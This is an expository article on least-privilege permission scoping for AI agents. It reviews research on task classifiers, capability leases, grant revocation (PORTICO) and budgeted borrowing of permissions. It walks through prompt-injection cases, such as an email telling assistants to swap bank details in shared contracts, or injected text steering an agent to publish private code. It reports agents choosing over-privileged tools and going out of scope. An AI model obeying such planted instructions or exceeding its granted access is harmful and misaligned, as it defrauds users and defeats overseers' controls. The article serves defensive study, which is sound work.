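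The prototype can't delay network requests in the same way, because a command usually needs the reply before it can continue. Instead, it sends them through a proxy that allows only certain domains. This limit is coarse, since reading a post on a social network and publishing one use the same domain. Surapani and colleagues similarly note that sandboxes in general can stop a command from erasing the disk but can't determine whether the user's task authorizes an email. An assistant that only has to revise and share a document is better off without a shell.

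A search tool would be useless if it could look at only one document. If the user asks for "the latest draft of the supply contract", the store can search all 500 documents with its own access and return a few titles. The runtime can then issue a handle for the document the user meant, so the planner receives the text of only that one. Limiting the query also helps. In Progent's example, the first policy permits a search only for emails from Alice with a particular subject line, and a later rule permits reading exactly the 20 most recent messages.

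Even titles can disclose a lot. A planner that searches for an employee's name together with "redundancy" may learn what it needs from the fact that a document exists. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old database problem, in which someone combines permitted queries to work out a fact that no single query would reveal. Limiting each search does not prevent this, because every search is allowed. They mention query budgets and labels that track where information came from, but regard both as directions for research.

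One object can have several names, or aliases, so a rule that checks only names can let an agent reach an object it shouldn't. The path `documents/17/../212` begins with the permitted document, but ".." means "go up one level", so a system that simplifies the path before opening it opens document 212. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file, is harder to spot because its name can look ordinary. If someone replaces `documents/17` with a link to the payroll, a rule that compares text will approve the path and the agent will read the payroll.

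The runtime should therefore work out which object a name refers to before deciding whether to allow the call, and it must then use that same object. If it checks the path and opens it in a separate step, somebody could swap the file for a link in between. Adam and colleagues place their check immediately before the operation, which leaves less time for a swap, though a check that looks only at the path's text would still accept the link. Opening the file once and keeping a handle to it avoids the problem, because a Unix file descriptor keeps referring to the opened file whatever happens to its name.

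Limiting a tool to one document is easier when the document store uses permanent identifiers, because 17 always refers to the same document. But a document can display content from another. If document 17 displays a live table from document 212, sharing 17 may also reveal part of 212 to the client, so the store's access rules must specify whose permission is needed to share that part.

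## Who decides what a task needs, and how often are they wrong?

The office assistant's user named the document, the recipient and the order of the work, which made the scope easy to set. Many requests are vaguer, such as "get the supply contract ready for the client". Someone then has to decide which document the user means, whether the assistant may change it, and whether "ready" includes sending it.

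Deciding what a task needs can go wrong in two ways. A false denial refuses a permission the task needs, and a surplus grant gives one it doesn't need. One scope can contain both errors. For example, if a task requires sharing document 17, an assistant that can read and write documents 17 and 18 but can't share 17 has two surplus permissions and still can't finish the task.

As with the access rules Saltzer and Schroeder discussed, people notice a false denial much sooner than a surplus grant, so their complaints tend to lead to wider scopes. If researchers judged a least-privilege mechanism only by the attacks it prevents, an agent with no permissions would score best. Surapani and colleagues want them to consider false denials and the burden on users as well, though they say the field has no agreed criteria for this.

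### A developer's list and a user's approval

The simplest way to set a scope is for a developer to list what the agent may access before deploying it. Text planted in a document can't change that list, so an attacker would have to mislead the developer, for instance with a false tool description. But the list has to cover every task the agent might receive, so it is too broad for almost any one of them.

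Permission lists in ordinary computing are often too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs attached to code repositories, had more privilege than they needed. It also cites a cloud vendor's finding that identities used only 1% of their permissions. Some unused permissions may still be needed, since a job that restores backups may go a year without running, but rare jobs are unlikely to explain the other 99%.

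A developer can instead start with a short list and have the agent ask a person for anything else. That person knows best what they wanted but gets tired of being asked. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, but someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to read the next one closely.

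An attacker who has steered the planner can influence what it requests, when it asks, and how it explains the request. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose that the software issuing permissions write the explanation instead, using facts it already has, such as the task and the permissions requested. The user would then see that an agent told to summarize some issues is requesting permission to read 22 private repositories, whatever reason the agent gives.

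Anthropic responded to the 93% figure with an "auto mode", which reduces the number of prompts by letting classifiers built on language models make many of the approval decisions. On a set of 52 overeager agent actions, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. The set is small and hand-picked, so the miss rate in everyday use could be quite different.

### Reading the task before the data

An agent's task usually arrives as text, so software can read it and choose the permissions before the agent opens any document. Instructions hidden in those documents then come too late to affect the choice. In 2024, AgentDojo tested an early version of this approach, a filter that hid every tool a model had not picked in advance.

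In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measures how often a classifier is wrong about which permissions a task needs. The test uses 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments. Each description is labelled with the permissions the task needs, out of 15 possible ones such as reading a database or sending external email. The classifier reads the description and gives each permission a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system grants a permission if its score passes a threshold, which is higher for dangerous permissions (0.7 in the standard setting) than for mild ones (0.3).

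Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the descriptions and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model given six worked examples in its prompt, and with a simple method based on word counts.

| Classifier | Tasks with a false denial | Tasks with a surplus grant |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 43% | 33% |
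| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% |

Stricter thresholds reduced surplus permissions but increased false denials. With a threshold of 0.8 for every permission, RoBERTa-large granted a third less surplus permission, weighted by risk, but 27% of tasks had a false denial. At its loosest setting, 16% of tasks had a false denial and 41% had a surplus permission. Before the experiment, Noyan had set two conditions for real use: false denials in fewer than 10% of tasks, and at least 90% of granted permissions correct, averaged across the permission types. No setting of either model met both.

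Which classifier is better depends on how harmful each type of error is. If the error rates in the table hold, Claude Haiku would make false denials in 110 of 1,000 tasks and surplus grants in 420. RoBERTa-large would make false denials in 210 and surplus grants in 230, so it would interrupt 100 more tasks but grant surplus permissions in 190 fewer.

Say that each interruption takes $2 of somebody's time. The 100 extra interruptions cost $200, which is worth paying if a surplus permission carries an expected loss of more than $200 ÷ 190, or about $1.05 per task. If the chance of misuse is one in 100,000, the break-even loss is about $105,000. A company whose surplus permissions mostly expose canteen menus should choose Claude Haiku, and one whose surplus permissions expose its customer database should probably choose RoBERTa-large. (The dollar amounts and the chance of misuse are invented.)

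This calculation assumes that the person who handles a false denial makes a good decision. A tired user who approves everything will grant some of the surplus permissions that the classifier denied, so the stricter classifier benefits the company less than calculated. The calculation also counts every surplus permission equally, unlike Noyan's main measure of risk.

That measure gives the most dangerous permissions a weight of three and the mildest a weight of one. Compared with granting all 15 permissions to every task, the weighted total fell by 27.9% when each department was limited to the permissions its staff might need, and by 84.4% when the classifier was added. The difference supports setting permissions by task, but the measure also counts false denials, where a needed permission is removed, as gains. The classifier alone cut the total by 84.2%, and the department limits added the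 other 0.2 points by removing two permissions that the tasks required.

The permissions in this test are also very coarse. The permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted surplus, and Noyan argues that a better classifier wouldn't help much, because one label covers both harmless and dangerous reads. Similarly, even if a classifier correctly predicted that the office assistant needs "read documents", that permission would still have to be limited to specific documents.

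An attacker can influence this classifier by getting text into the task description, for example when a user pastes an email into the request. Noyan accepts that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". Every description in the test was legitimate, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could cause an over-grant.

As a backstop, Noyan wrote fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading uploaded files and making web requests. The rules ignore the task description, so a poisoned description can't change them. They never fired while the RoBERTa-large classifier was working. With the classifier bypassed, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In the worst case, 28 of 90 data-analysis tasks could not make web requests because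 the department was also allowed to read uploaded files, although none of the 28 needed to read one. A rule that waited until the agent tried to use both permissions would avoid nearly all of these false denials, but Noyan has not tested one.

Some requests don't contain enough information for any classifier to determine what the task needs. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, a system that works out the permitted calls from the user's words, including argument values such as the amount of a payment. Some of the paper's tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The user's words don't specify those instructions, so PAuth should stop the resulting calls and ask the user. This interrupts even users who wrote the file themselves, because PAuth can't safely assume they did.

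### Models that write the policy

A classifier chooses from a short list of permissions, whereas a language model can write a policy that names individual files. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) test how well models write such policies, using AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic terminal tasks. The model receives an instruction and the terminal environment, and must state which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs check whether the task still works under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

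Leading models often omitted permissions that the chain of commands required while also granting unused or sensitive ones. A model could miss a permission because the instruction doesn't mention it. For example, a command that runs a program's tests might also need to read a configuration file and execute an interpreter. Telling the model to grant more access might restore the missing permissions, but it would probably add more unnecessary ones too. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites this combination of errors as evidence that authority does not lie on a single scale from strict to permissive.

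Letting the models reason for longer did not solve the problem. Each model erred more consistently in one direction, with some writing policies that were too broad for the task and others writing policies that were too tight. Yan and colleagues suggest that finding every necessary file and rejecting every unnecessary one is too much for a single step. Their method has the model first simulate the task and list whatever it would need, then check how sensitive each entry is and whether the task justifies it. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks on every model they tested.

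A model that examines the environment before writing a policy may read text that an attacker left there. Progent partly avoids this by having the model write the first policy before the agent reads untrusted data. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents another approach, IntentCap. A model can propose any scope, but ordinary software, called the checker, decides whether to accept it.

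IntentCap issues leases, which are short-lived capabilities. A lease specifies an operation, an object, the arguments, the number of uses and an expiry, and only one source may fill each field. The user supplies the goal, the selected files, the destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions supply the procedure, and the tool's schema supplies the form of the call. Results from earlier calls can supply data but can't determine where it goes.

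Suppose a user selects two PDFs and asks an agent to extract their tables, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue in a named GitHub repository. The model proposes a lease for creating the issue and must cite the part of the user's request that names the repository. If the names match, the checker permits one issue, after which the lease expires. If hidden text in a PDF causes the model to name an attacker's repository, the model can't cite that name in the user's request, so the checker refuses the lease. The same check catches the error if the model mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

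Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted none that it should have refused. In a separate test of legitimate work, IntentCap covered all 3,813 reference actions. Separating the four sources seems to prevent wrong acceptances. When the researchers treated them as one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events, or 94%.

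These results are preliminary because the recorded events stay the same after a refusal, whereas an attacker would adapt. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested adaptive attacks on the steps that label each source or write the leases. The labels can also cause false denials. If a user pastes a document into a message, the prototype can't determine who wrote it, so it doesn't accept a destination or an approval from that text. A user who pasted in a client's email and asked for a reply might have to enter the client's address separately.

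### Showing a tool only when it is due

The tool filter in AgentDojo chose tools once, at the start of the task. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* proposes choosing again at every step and hiding a risky tool until some trusted fact justifies showing it. Each tool has a contract that lists what must be true before it can run, what becomes true afterwards, and how risky it is. For example, a tool for sending email requires a confirmed recipient. The runtime finds a sequence of tools that leads from the current situation to the user's goal and shows the planner only the next one, provided any required authorization is in place.

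If the user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget, the planner first has tools for finding and reading the email. The sending tool becomes available only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the user asks for a summary, the sending tool never becomes available, because no sequence of steps that produces a summary uses it.

The runtime scores each path by adding a risk penalty to its number of steps, then chooses the path with the lowest score. A tool has a risk of 0 if it only reads, 1 if it makes a reversible change, and 4 if its effects are irreversible or external. The penalty is the total risk multiplied by λ, which the operator sets according to how much risk matters. With λ at 0.5, a single irreversible step scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the runtime chooses it over a path of four read-only steps, which scores 4. With λ at 2, the irreversible step scores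 9, so the runtime chooses the read-only path.

Setting λ too low causes false denials. The runtime picks the risky shortcut, then stops because nobody has authorized it. In the tests, a λ of 0.5 blocked half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool, while a λ of 2 blocked none.

The tests used about 100 tools, 26 of them risky, and an artificial agent that obeyed every injected instruction it could. With all the tools visible, every attack succeeded. A filter that showed only the next useful tool, without considering authorization, let through 25% of attacks, and the full method let through none. With seven real language models, the attack success rate also fell from 25% to zero.

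The figures are uniform because of how the researchers built the test. They put a risky shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks they attacked, and those 20 account for the 25%. The experiment confirms that a planner can't call a tool the runtime doesn't offer, but it doesn't measure how often real tasks contain such shortcuts.

How well the method works depends on who can establish the authorizing fact. When the researchers allowed injected text to mark a recipient as confirmed, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time. Their own test for authorization is fairly lenient. Reading an email counts as confirming the recipient, because the address comes from verified metadata, and reading a file counts as approval to delete it, which might surprise the user. The method also doesn't restrict the tool's arguments, including the recipient's address.

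### When the agent asks for more

Even a carefully chosen scope will sometimes be too narrow, because an agent may discover halfway through a job that it needs another file. When the agent asks for more access, the PORTICO monitor lets it select a rule already declared for the task, but not create a new one. Other systems leave more of this decision to the planner, which is a problem if planners ask for too much access.

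*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents choose stronger tools than they need. In its ToolPrivBench scenarios, an agent can choose between weaker and stronger tools that are all sufficient for the task. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of the 11 models chose a stronger tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. They did so more often after a weaker tool had failed temporarily. A timeout doesn't show that a task needs more privilege, so a request for stronger access just after such a failure is poor evidence that the agent needs it. An attacker who can make a tool fail might be able to provoke such a request.

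General safety training did not reliably teach models to prefer the weaker tool, and prompt instructions helped only a little once tools began to fail. Additional training on this specific choice worked much better, and the models kept their general abilities.

A simpler remedy is to show the planner how much privilege each tool carries. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this on all 544 scenarios with eight models. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the choice of a more privileged tool until the agent had tried the ordinary ones. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best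 configuration, the share of scenarios that an agent completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

The planner's restraint is thus useful but can't be the only limit. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose combining it with an enforced limit in a scheme they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow others within bounds its owner sets, drawing on a budget that refills over time. Borrowed permissions expire, and the agent can return them early to save budget. The planner sees how much of the budget each permission uses, but separate software enforces those amounts.

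Each permission has a weight, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The price per minute is

```
price = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + ...)        s = 1 / (1 − φ)
```

where w is the weight of each borrowed permission and h is a surcharge that starts at 1 and grows with repeated requests. The number φ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination. The main example forbids combining untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out or change something. A session with one of the three has φ = 1/3, so s = 1.5. With two, s = 3. The software refuses the third at any price, and it remembers what the session has touched even after a permission expires.

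Suppose the agent has read public issues, which count as untrusted input, and now has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Read access costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Read and write access together cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute, because writing to a public repository can send data out. The agent reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six at a slightly higher price of 14 units per minute, and then returns both permissions. This costs 93 units in total, whereas borrowing both for 20 minutes would have cost 240. Most of the saving comes from returning the permissions after 12 minutes, since holding both for that long would have cost 144.

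In a second example, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to one private repository per minute, and the repeated requests raise its budget use from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute, until the budget doesn't cover a ninth repository. The budget slows the agent down, but the software prevents the leak by refusing to let it open a pull request on a public repository, which would complete the forbidden combination.

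Both examples come from a short simulation with chosen numbers, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa warn against treating them as experimental results. The scheme also produces false denials. A user who legitimately wants to move private code into a public repository would need a special exception, because the agent's session may already contain untrusted input. An attacker can also make the agent waste its budget, which blocks legitimate work until the budget refills or the owner approves more.

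The limit on total borrowing holds for any positive weights, but the weights and the budget's size determine how often the agent must interrupt its owner and how much access an attacker can get before the budget runs out. Whoever sets them still has to trade off false denials against surplus grants.

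## What goes wrong when a permission outlives its purpose?

Under elastic least privilege, an agent has an incentive to return a permission early, because keeping it uses up the budget. Most agents have no such incentive, so they hold a permission until the session closes or the credential expires, even if they stop needing it sooner. Santos-Grueiro calls the result lingering authority, meaning that a temporary capability stays usable after the part of the task that justified it has finished. A handle is stale once its grant has lost its justification, whether or not it still works, so lingering authority leaves the agent with stale handles that still work.

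### A write after the share

The user asked the office assistant to revise document 17 and then share it once with a client. Suppose document 17 is a supply contract, and the store shares documents by sending a link to the live version, as many online services do. After the assistant revises the contract and sends the link, the planner can't share it again, because the runtime allows only one share. But the planner can still write to the contract, because this runtime revokes permissions only when the session closes.

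An hour later, in the same session, the user asks the assistant to sort the morning's email. One message contains hidden instructions for any assistant that reads it to replace the bank details in every contract it can edit. The planner proposes a write to document 17, and the runtime dispatches it because the grant still covers that document. The next time the client opens the link, the contract shows the attacker's account number and appears to come from the user.

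A narrower tool would not have helped, since the task required permission to write to exactly this document. While the contract was a private draft, the user could have noticed a bad edit before it went out. After the share, the same permission lets the planner change what the client reads, and nobody reviews the change first. The runtime could have prevented this by revoking the right to write as soon as the store confirmed the share. (If the store had sent the client a copy, the later write would have spoiled only the user's own version.)

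Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for a wider problem, in which a permission becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on. This can happen because the task is complete, the user has changed the instructions, or the document has become more sensitive. A call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth, after the agent has delegated work several times. An expiry time solves only part of this problem because it isn't tied to the progress of the work. If the assistant's token lasts ten minutes, the attack still succeeds when the email arrives before the token expires, and a legitimate revision that takes eleven minutes fails.

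Shutting down an agent may not end its permissions. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that credentials and queued jobs can outlive the process that created them.

### How PORTICO ends a permission

PORTICO, Santos-Grueiro's monitor for coding agents, tries to end each temporary permission when the work that needed it ends. Every call from the planner to a tool must pass through the monitor. Before the work begins, somebody writes a task contract that lists the permissions the agent starts with, the further permissions it may request and the events that end them, and the things it must never do. A compiler turns the contract into fixed rules for the monitor, so no language model has to interpret the contract while the agent works.

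Santos-Grueiro's running example is a coding agent that has to add an optional timeout, a limit on how long a program waits, to a small Python project. The contract amounts to this:

```
from the start:  read and write  src/api.py, tests/test_api.py
on request:      read and write  src/serialization.py
                 read            tests/test_serialization.py
                 until the tests pass, the subgoal is complete
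                 or the phase ends
never:           read notes/packaging.md, write requirements.txt,
                 use the network
```

The agent can start work on `src/api.py` immediately. The new timeout may also have to pass through `src/serialization.py`, which converts data into a form the program can store or send. The contract allows for this without giving the agent access to that file at the start.

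In the trace, the planner requests permission to read `notes/packaging.md`, and PORTICO denies the request because no rule in the contract permits it. The planner then requests access to `src/serialization.py`. Naming the file in a request doesn't open it, so PORTICO checks the request against the contract's rules and the current phase of the work, finds a match, and grants access.

The grant creates two handles: `g0001:r1` for reading and writing `src/serialization.py`, and `g0001:r2` for reading its test. Both appear in the planner's tool list on the next turn. Each handle's record also includes its epoch, the period during which that grant is live, and PORTICO checks the epoch on every call. If the agent needs the file again after that period, it has to obtain a new grant with new handles, and the old ones remain invalid.

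The planner edits the file, and PORTICO runs the test. When the test passes, PORTICO closes the grant before processing the planner's next call. The two handles disappear from the tool list, but the permissions for `src/api.py` remain, so the agent can continue the task. The path and the old handle are still in the conversation, since revocation doesn't erase what the model has read. If the planner sends the old handle again, PORTICO detects that the handle's epoch has closed and refuses the call before the file is accessed.

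Santos-Grueiro wants such a monitor to have three properties. Minimality means the planner can use only what the current state of the task justifies. Justified expansion means the planner gains a further permission only through a logged grant that matches a declared rule. Closure means that after the closing event, the permission ends before the monitor evaluates another call.

The argument that PORTICO has these properties goes step by step through a task. They hold at the start because the first permissions come straight from the contract. At each later step, PORTICO removes closed grants and recomputes the planner's permissions from the initial ones and the remaining grants, adding a permission only when a rule matches. So if the properties held before the step, they hold after it. This assumes that every call goes through PORTICO, that its catalog correctly describes what each tool does,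 and that PORTICO can put closures and calls in a definite order, which is harder when a call is already under way.

### Why the planner can't declare the work finished

PORTICO needs evidence that the work is finished before it can close a grant. It accepts the result of a test it launched itself, the workflow software's report that a subgoal or phase has ended, or an authenticated decision by a person. If the planner writes "subgoal complete", PORTICO logs this as untrusted text and leaves the grant unchanged.

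The runtime should not extend a grant on the planner's request alone, because injected text may have prompted the request. Letting the planner close a grant early seems less dangerous, since it gives an attacker no new access, and elastic least privilege allows agents to do this. But injected text could lead the planner to give up a permission in the middle of a job. And if the runtime relied on the planner to report that it had finished, an attacker could keep a permission open by telling the planner never to report it. A runtime could accept early returns if it had another way to close the grant, though a job would occasionally be interrupted.

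The planner can still influence when a grant ends, because it writes the code under test and could keep the test from passing by leaving that code broken. The example contract limits this by ending the grant when the phase ends, whatever the test result. It also lets the planner read the serialization test but not edit it, so the planner can't change the conditions for passing.

Models are also poor judges of whether a permission still holds. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of case histories. For example, an organization lets a manager export data, the manager passes the permission on to an agent, and the organization then revokes the manager's permission. The agent must stop if its permission came only from the manager, but it may continue if the organization had also given it permission directly. Before the revocation, the two versions look alike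 because the agent can export data in both. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both versions correctly.

Four open-weight models got between 0 and 2 of the 16 pairs right when working from a short extract of the events, and 15 or 16 when a trusted system also supplied the current decision. The low scores were partly due to the extracts, which stopped at 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) and could leave out the grant that mattered. But Choi and colleagues also found models answering wrongly from saved records that contained enough information for the cases tested. So it makes sense for the runtime to keep the record of current permissions and look up the answer, as PORTICO does, instead of leaving the planner to work it out from the conversation.

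### What PORTICO prevented and what it cost

Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO mainly with Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight coding model, in small repositories built for the tests. Suite A has 17 scenarios with forbidden files and actions placed within the agent's reach. Suite B has 37 coding tasks, many of which need a file outside the initial permissions. Suite C has 14 legitimate tasks surrounded by hostile or misleading text.

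The model attempted each of these tasks five times under five arrangements. Full access gave it every tool and broad reach. The static allowlist permitted the same tools and paths for every task. The sandbox confined the agent to its workspace and blocked sensitive paths and network traffic. PORTICO ran in two versions, one with only the initial permissions and one that could also grant more.

| | Full access | Static allowlist | Sandbox | PORTICO, initial permissions only | PORTICO with grants |
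|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A: violation rate | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Suite B: success | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Suite B: stayed in scope | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Suite C: violation rate | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Suite C: success | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The allowlist did badly in Suite A because the same tool can read both a file the task needs and a file the agent must leave alone. In a follow-up test of this problem, the agent completed all 20 runs under the three older arrangements but took a forbidden detour in every one. Under PORTICO, it completed all 20 without a detour.

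The agent got stuck in most of Suite B when it had only its initial permissions. With PORTICO's grants, it finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under either the allowlist or the sandbox, a difference of about one run in ten.

PORTICO's violation rate in the table had to be zero unless PORTICO had a bug or a call bypassed it, because Santos-Grueiro scored violations against the same contract that PORTICO enforces. The success rates are more informative because nothing in the design guarantees them.

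A contract can also be wrong. When Santos-Grueiro changed the timeout contract so that it offered the packaging note by mistake, PORTICO let the agent read the note. Removing the rule for `src/serialization.py` blocked the legitimate work. Santos-Grueiro is the paper's only author, so one person designed the monitor, the contracts and the traps. The paper doesn't measure how long a contract takes to write, or whether two people would write the same one.

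Suite A consists of traps, so its high violation rates don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Santos-Grueiro also set 14 tasks in real Python projects, including Flask and Requests. The agent finished all of them without a forbidden effect under every arrangement, including full access. PORTICO issued grants in all 14 tasks and did not keep the agent from finishing any of them, but it had no violations to prevent.

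### The same grants with and without revocation

None of these arrangements isolates the effect of revocation, because the older ones differ from PORTICO in several ways. Santos-Grueiro therefore built a comparison system that starts with the same permissions as PORTICO and makes the same grants on the same turns, but never takes them back. In ten runs, the agent finished the task and stayed in scope under both systems. It then tried to reread a file after the point when PORTICO closes that file's grant. PORTICO refused in all ten runs, and the comparison system allowed it in all ten.

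Rereading a file usually does little harm, since the planner may still have the text in its conversation. Later writes are a better test. In six scripted cases, the agent used a write handle once and tried it again after closure. PORTICO blocked all six repeat writes, and the comparison system carried them all out. The result was the same in six cases where a live model received a malicious instruction to reuse an old handle to change a file, tamper with the repository's version-control data, or send something over the network.

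Santos-Grueiro used separate files that PORTICO never read to score what happened after closure, so these results avoid the circularity of the contract scores. They still follow from the design, since a system that never revokes will accept an old handle and one that checks the epoch will refuse it. The tests confirm that the code works as intended, but they can't show how often an agent would misuse a stale handle, because each case deliberately sets up the misuse. Santos-Grueiro also warns against treating the results as estimates of how often such exploits occur.

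*When Consent Outlives Context* found that approvals kept from earlier tasks raised the success rate of prompt injection by up to 35.1 percentage points, though hardly at all for two of the six models. The increase disappeared completely only when approvals stopped carrying over to later tasks.

Santos-Grueiro also ran three of the grant tasks with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 and Claude completed all three under PORTICO, while Gemini completed one. Each model completed the same number under the system that never revokes access, so revocation does not seem to explain Gemini's failures. With full access, GPT-5.5 went out of scope in two of its three runs. Three tasks per model are too few to compare the models, but the results suggest that stronger models can also go out of scope when their access is not restricted.

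### When a grant closes too early

Revocation didn't lower the success rate in the ten-run comparison, but it did in supplementary runs on real projects. Santos-Grueiro grouped these runs into 42 cells, each combining one task contract with one model and setup. The agent succeeded in all 42 cells when it kept its grants for the whole task, and in 31 under PORTICO. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to grants that closed too early, contracts that provided no trusted way to reopen them, and planners that didn't request a new grant. PORTICO recorded no violations in any cell.

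The document task could fail in the same way. Suppose the assistant has shared document 17, and the user then notices a typo and asks the assistant to fix the second paragraph. The runtime has correctly revoked write access by then. The new request is a good reason to restore it, and the runtime can trust the request because it comes directly from the user. But if no rule restores write access for late corrections, the assistant can't fix the typo.

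Santos-Grueiro recommends reopening access through a trusted event, such as a person's approval, a new phase of the workflow, or progress the monitor itself has observed. An operator tired of interrupted tasks may prefer to make every grant last until the end of the session, which would bring back the problem PORTICO was meant to solve.

### Hiding an option and refusing it

When PORTICO closes a grant, it removes the handle from the planner's tool list and refuses the handle if the planner still sends it. To test whether the removal adds anything beyond the refusal, Santos-Grueiro built a version that keeps showing the planner a broad menu of options but applies the same rules when a call arrives.

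In the 20 runs of four tasks that continued after a grant had closed, neither PORTICO nor the version with the broad menu carried out a forbidden effect. The planner made more forbidden proposals when it could see all the options. The broad-menu version blocked 84, while PORTICO blocked 67. The planner made fewer with PORTICO in three of the four tasks and the same number in the other. In a further eight tasks, however, PORTICO blocked 48 proposals and the broad-menu version blocked 39.

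The protection here therefore comes from the check made at the time of the call. Shortening the menu may save the planner some wasted attempts, but the results are too mixed to count on it. A shorter menu could matter more if the check had gaps, because a planner may be less likely to try an option it doesn't see. This experiment did not test that.

The agent finished its work in only 5 of those 20 runs under either version. It also finished 5 under the system that never revokes permissions, so something other than revocation must be the cause, perhaps the difficulty of the tasks or the narrowness of the grants. With a looser filter, the agent finished all 20 runs but stayed in scope in only 15. If Santos-Grueiro had counted only completed tasks, the loosest control would have looked best.

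### Access left active in companies

Tests on a few dozen tasks can't show how often permissions outlive their purpose. Two security companies, 1Password and Token Security, have published figures on this, but both sell products meant to reduce the problem.

1Password's survey covered 1,000 employees of American companies with at least 250 staff, in late May and early June 2026. Half worked in development or engineering and half in IT or security. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports that 40% of the developers give agents access that nobody revokes when a task is complete. Among all respondents, 34% said their company had failed to replace credentials used by software, or had left them active longer than intended. When asked what they would need before using agents more widely, 47% wanted credentials that expire after each task.

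Ending access can also break things that depend on it. In the same survey, the most common complaint, at 38%, was disruption from credential problems, such as expired or revoked credentials. One network administrator described a major outage caused by an agent using an expired credential, which nobody knew about until systems broke. Early expiry isn't necessarily the greater danger, though. People notice wrongly denied access sooner than excess access, so a survey probably undercounts the credentials that companies leave active.

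*1Password launches privileged access tools for AI agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, in the same week, 1Password launched a product that creates an account for one task and deletes it when the work is finished. The survey's results could help sell the product. They also depend on what respondents remembered and were willing to admit, since nobody inspected the companies' systems.

Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* draws on the systems of the company's own customers. It reports that nobody had used 65.4% of agentic chatbots since their creation, yet their access remained active. Employees set up these chatbots on services such as OpenAI's custom GPTs and connect them to company data or tools. Of the chatbots with access to external tools, 41% could both read and write. Hard-coded credentials, which are fixed keys stored in a chatbot's settings, accounted for 51% of external actions.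 Such a key often has no expiry date and works until somebody replaces it.

Token Security doesn't state how many customers or chatbots it counted, and companies that buy its product may differ from others. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, compares the unused chatbots to forgotten service accounts. He argues that the access is harder to notice in a chatbot because users see a helpful assistant and not the credential behind it.

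An unused chatbot would also keep its permissions under a system that revokes them only when work is finished. If nobody gives it a task, no test passes and no phase ends, so nothing triggers the revocation. Such permissions need a time limit as well, so that they expire even if the work never begins.

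## How is a capability taken back?

An expiry time ends a permission without anyone having to act, which suits a chatbot that nobody uses, but it can't respond to events. If the office assistant must lose write access to document 17 as soon as the client has the link, the runtime has to take back a capability that the planner can already use. Some computer scientists have argued that capability systems can't do this.

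### The claim that capabilities are irrevocable

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the name "Irrevocability Myth" for the mistaken belief that access given through a capability lasts as long as the holder wants it. The paper traces this belief to two true statements. Nobody else can remove a capability from a program that holds it, not even the creator of the object, and the capability is enough on its own to reach the object.

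It doesn't follow, because the owner can hand over an intermediary instead. In the paper's example, Alice wants to let Bob use an object called Carol but be able to stop him later. She gives Bob a forwarder that passes his messages on to Carol, and she keeps a switch that breaks the connection. For the office assistant, this could look as follows:

```
link = document 17

write(text):   if link is empty, refuse        # for the planner
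               otherwise write text to link

revoke():      empty the link                  # for the runtime only
```

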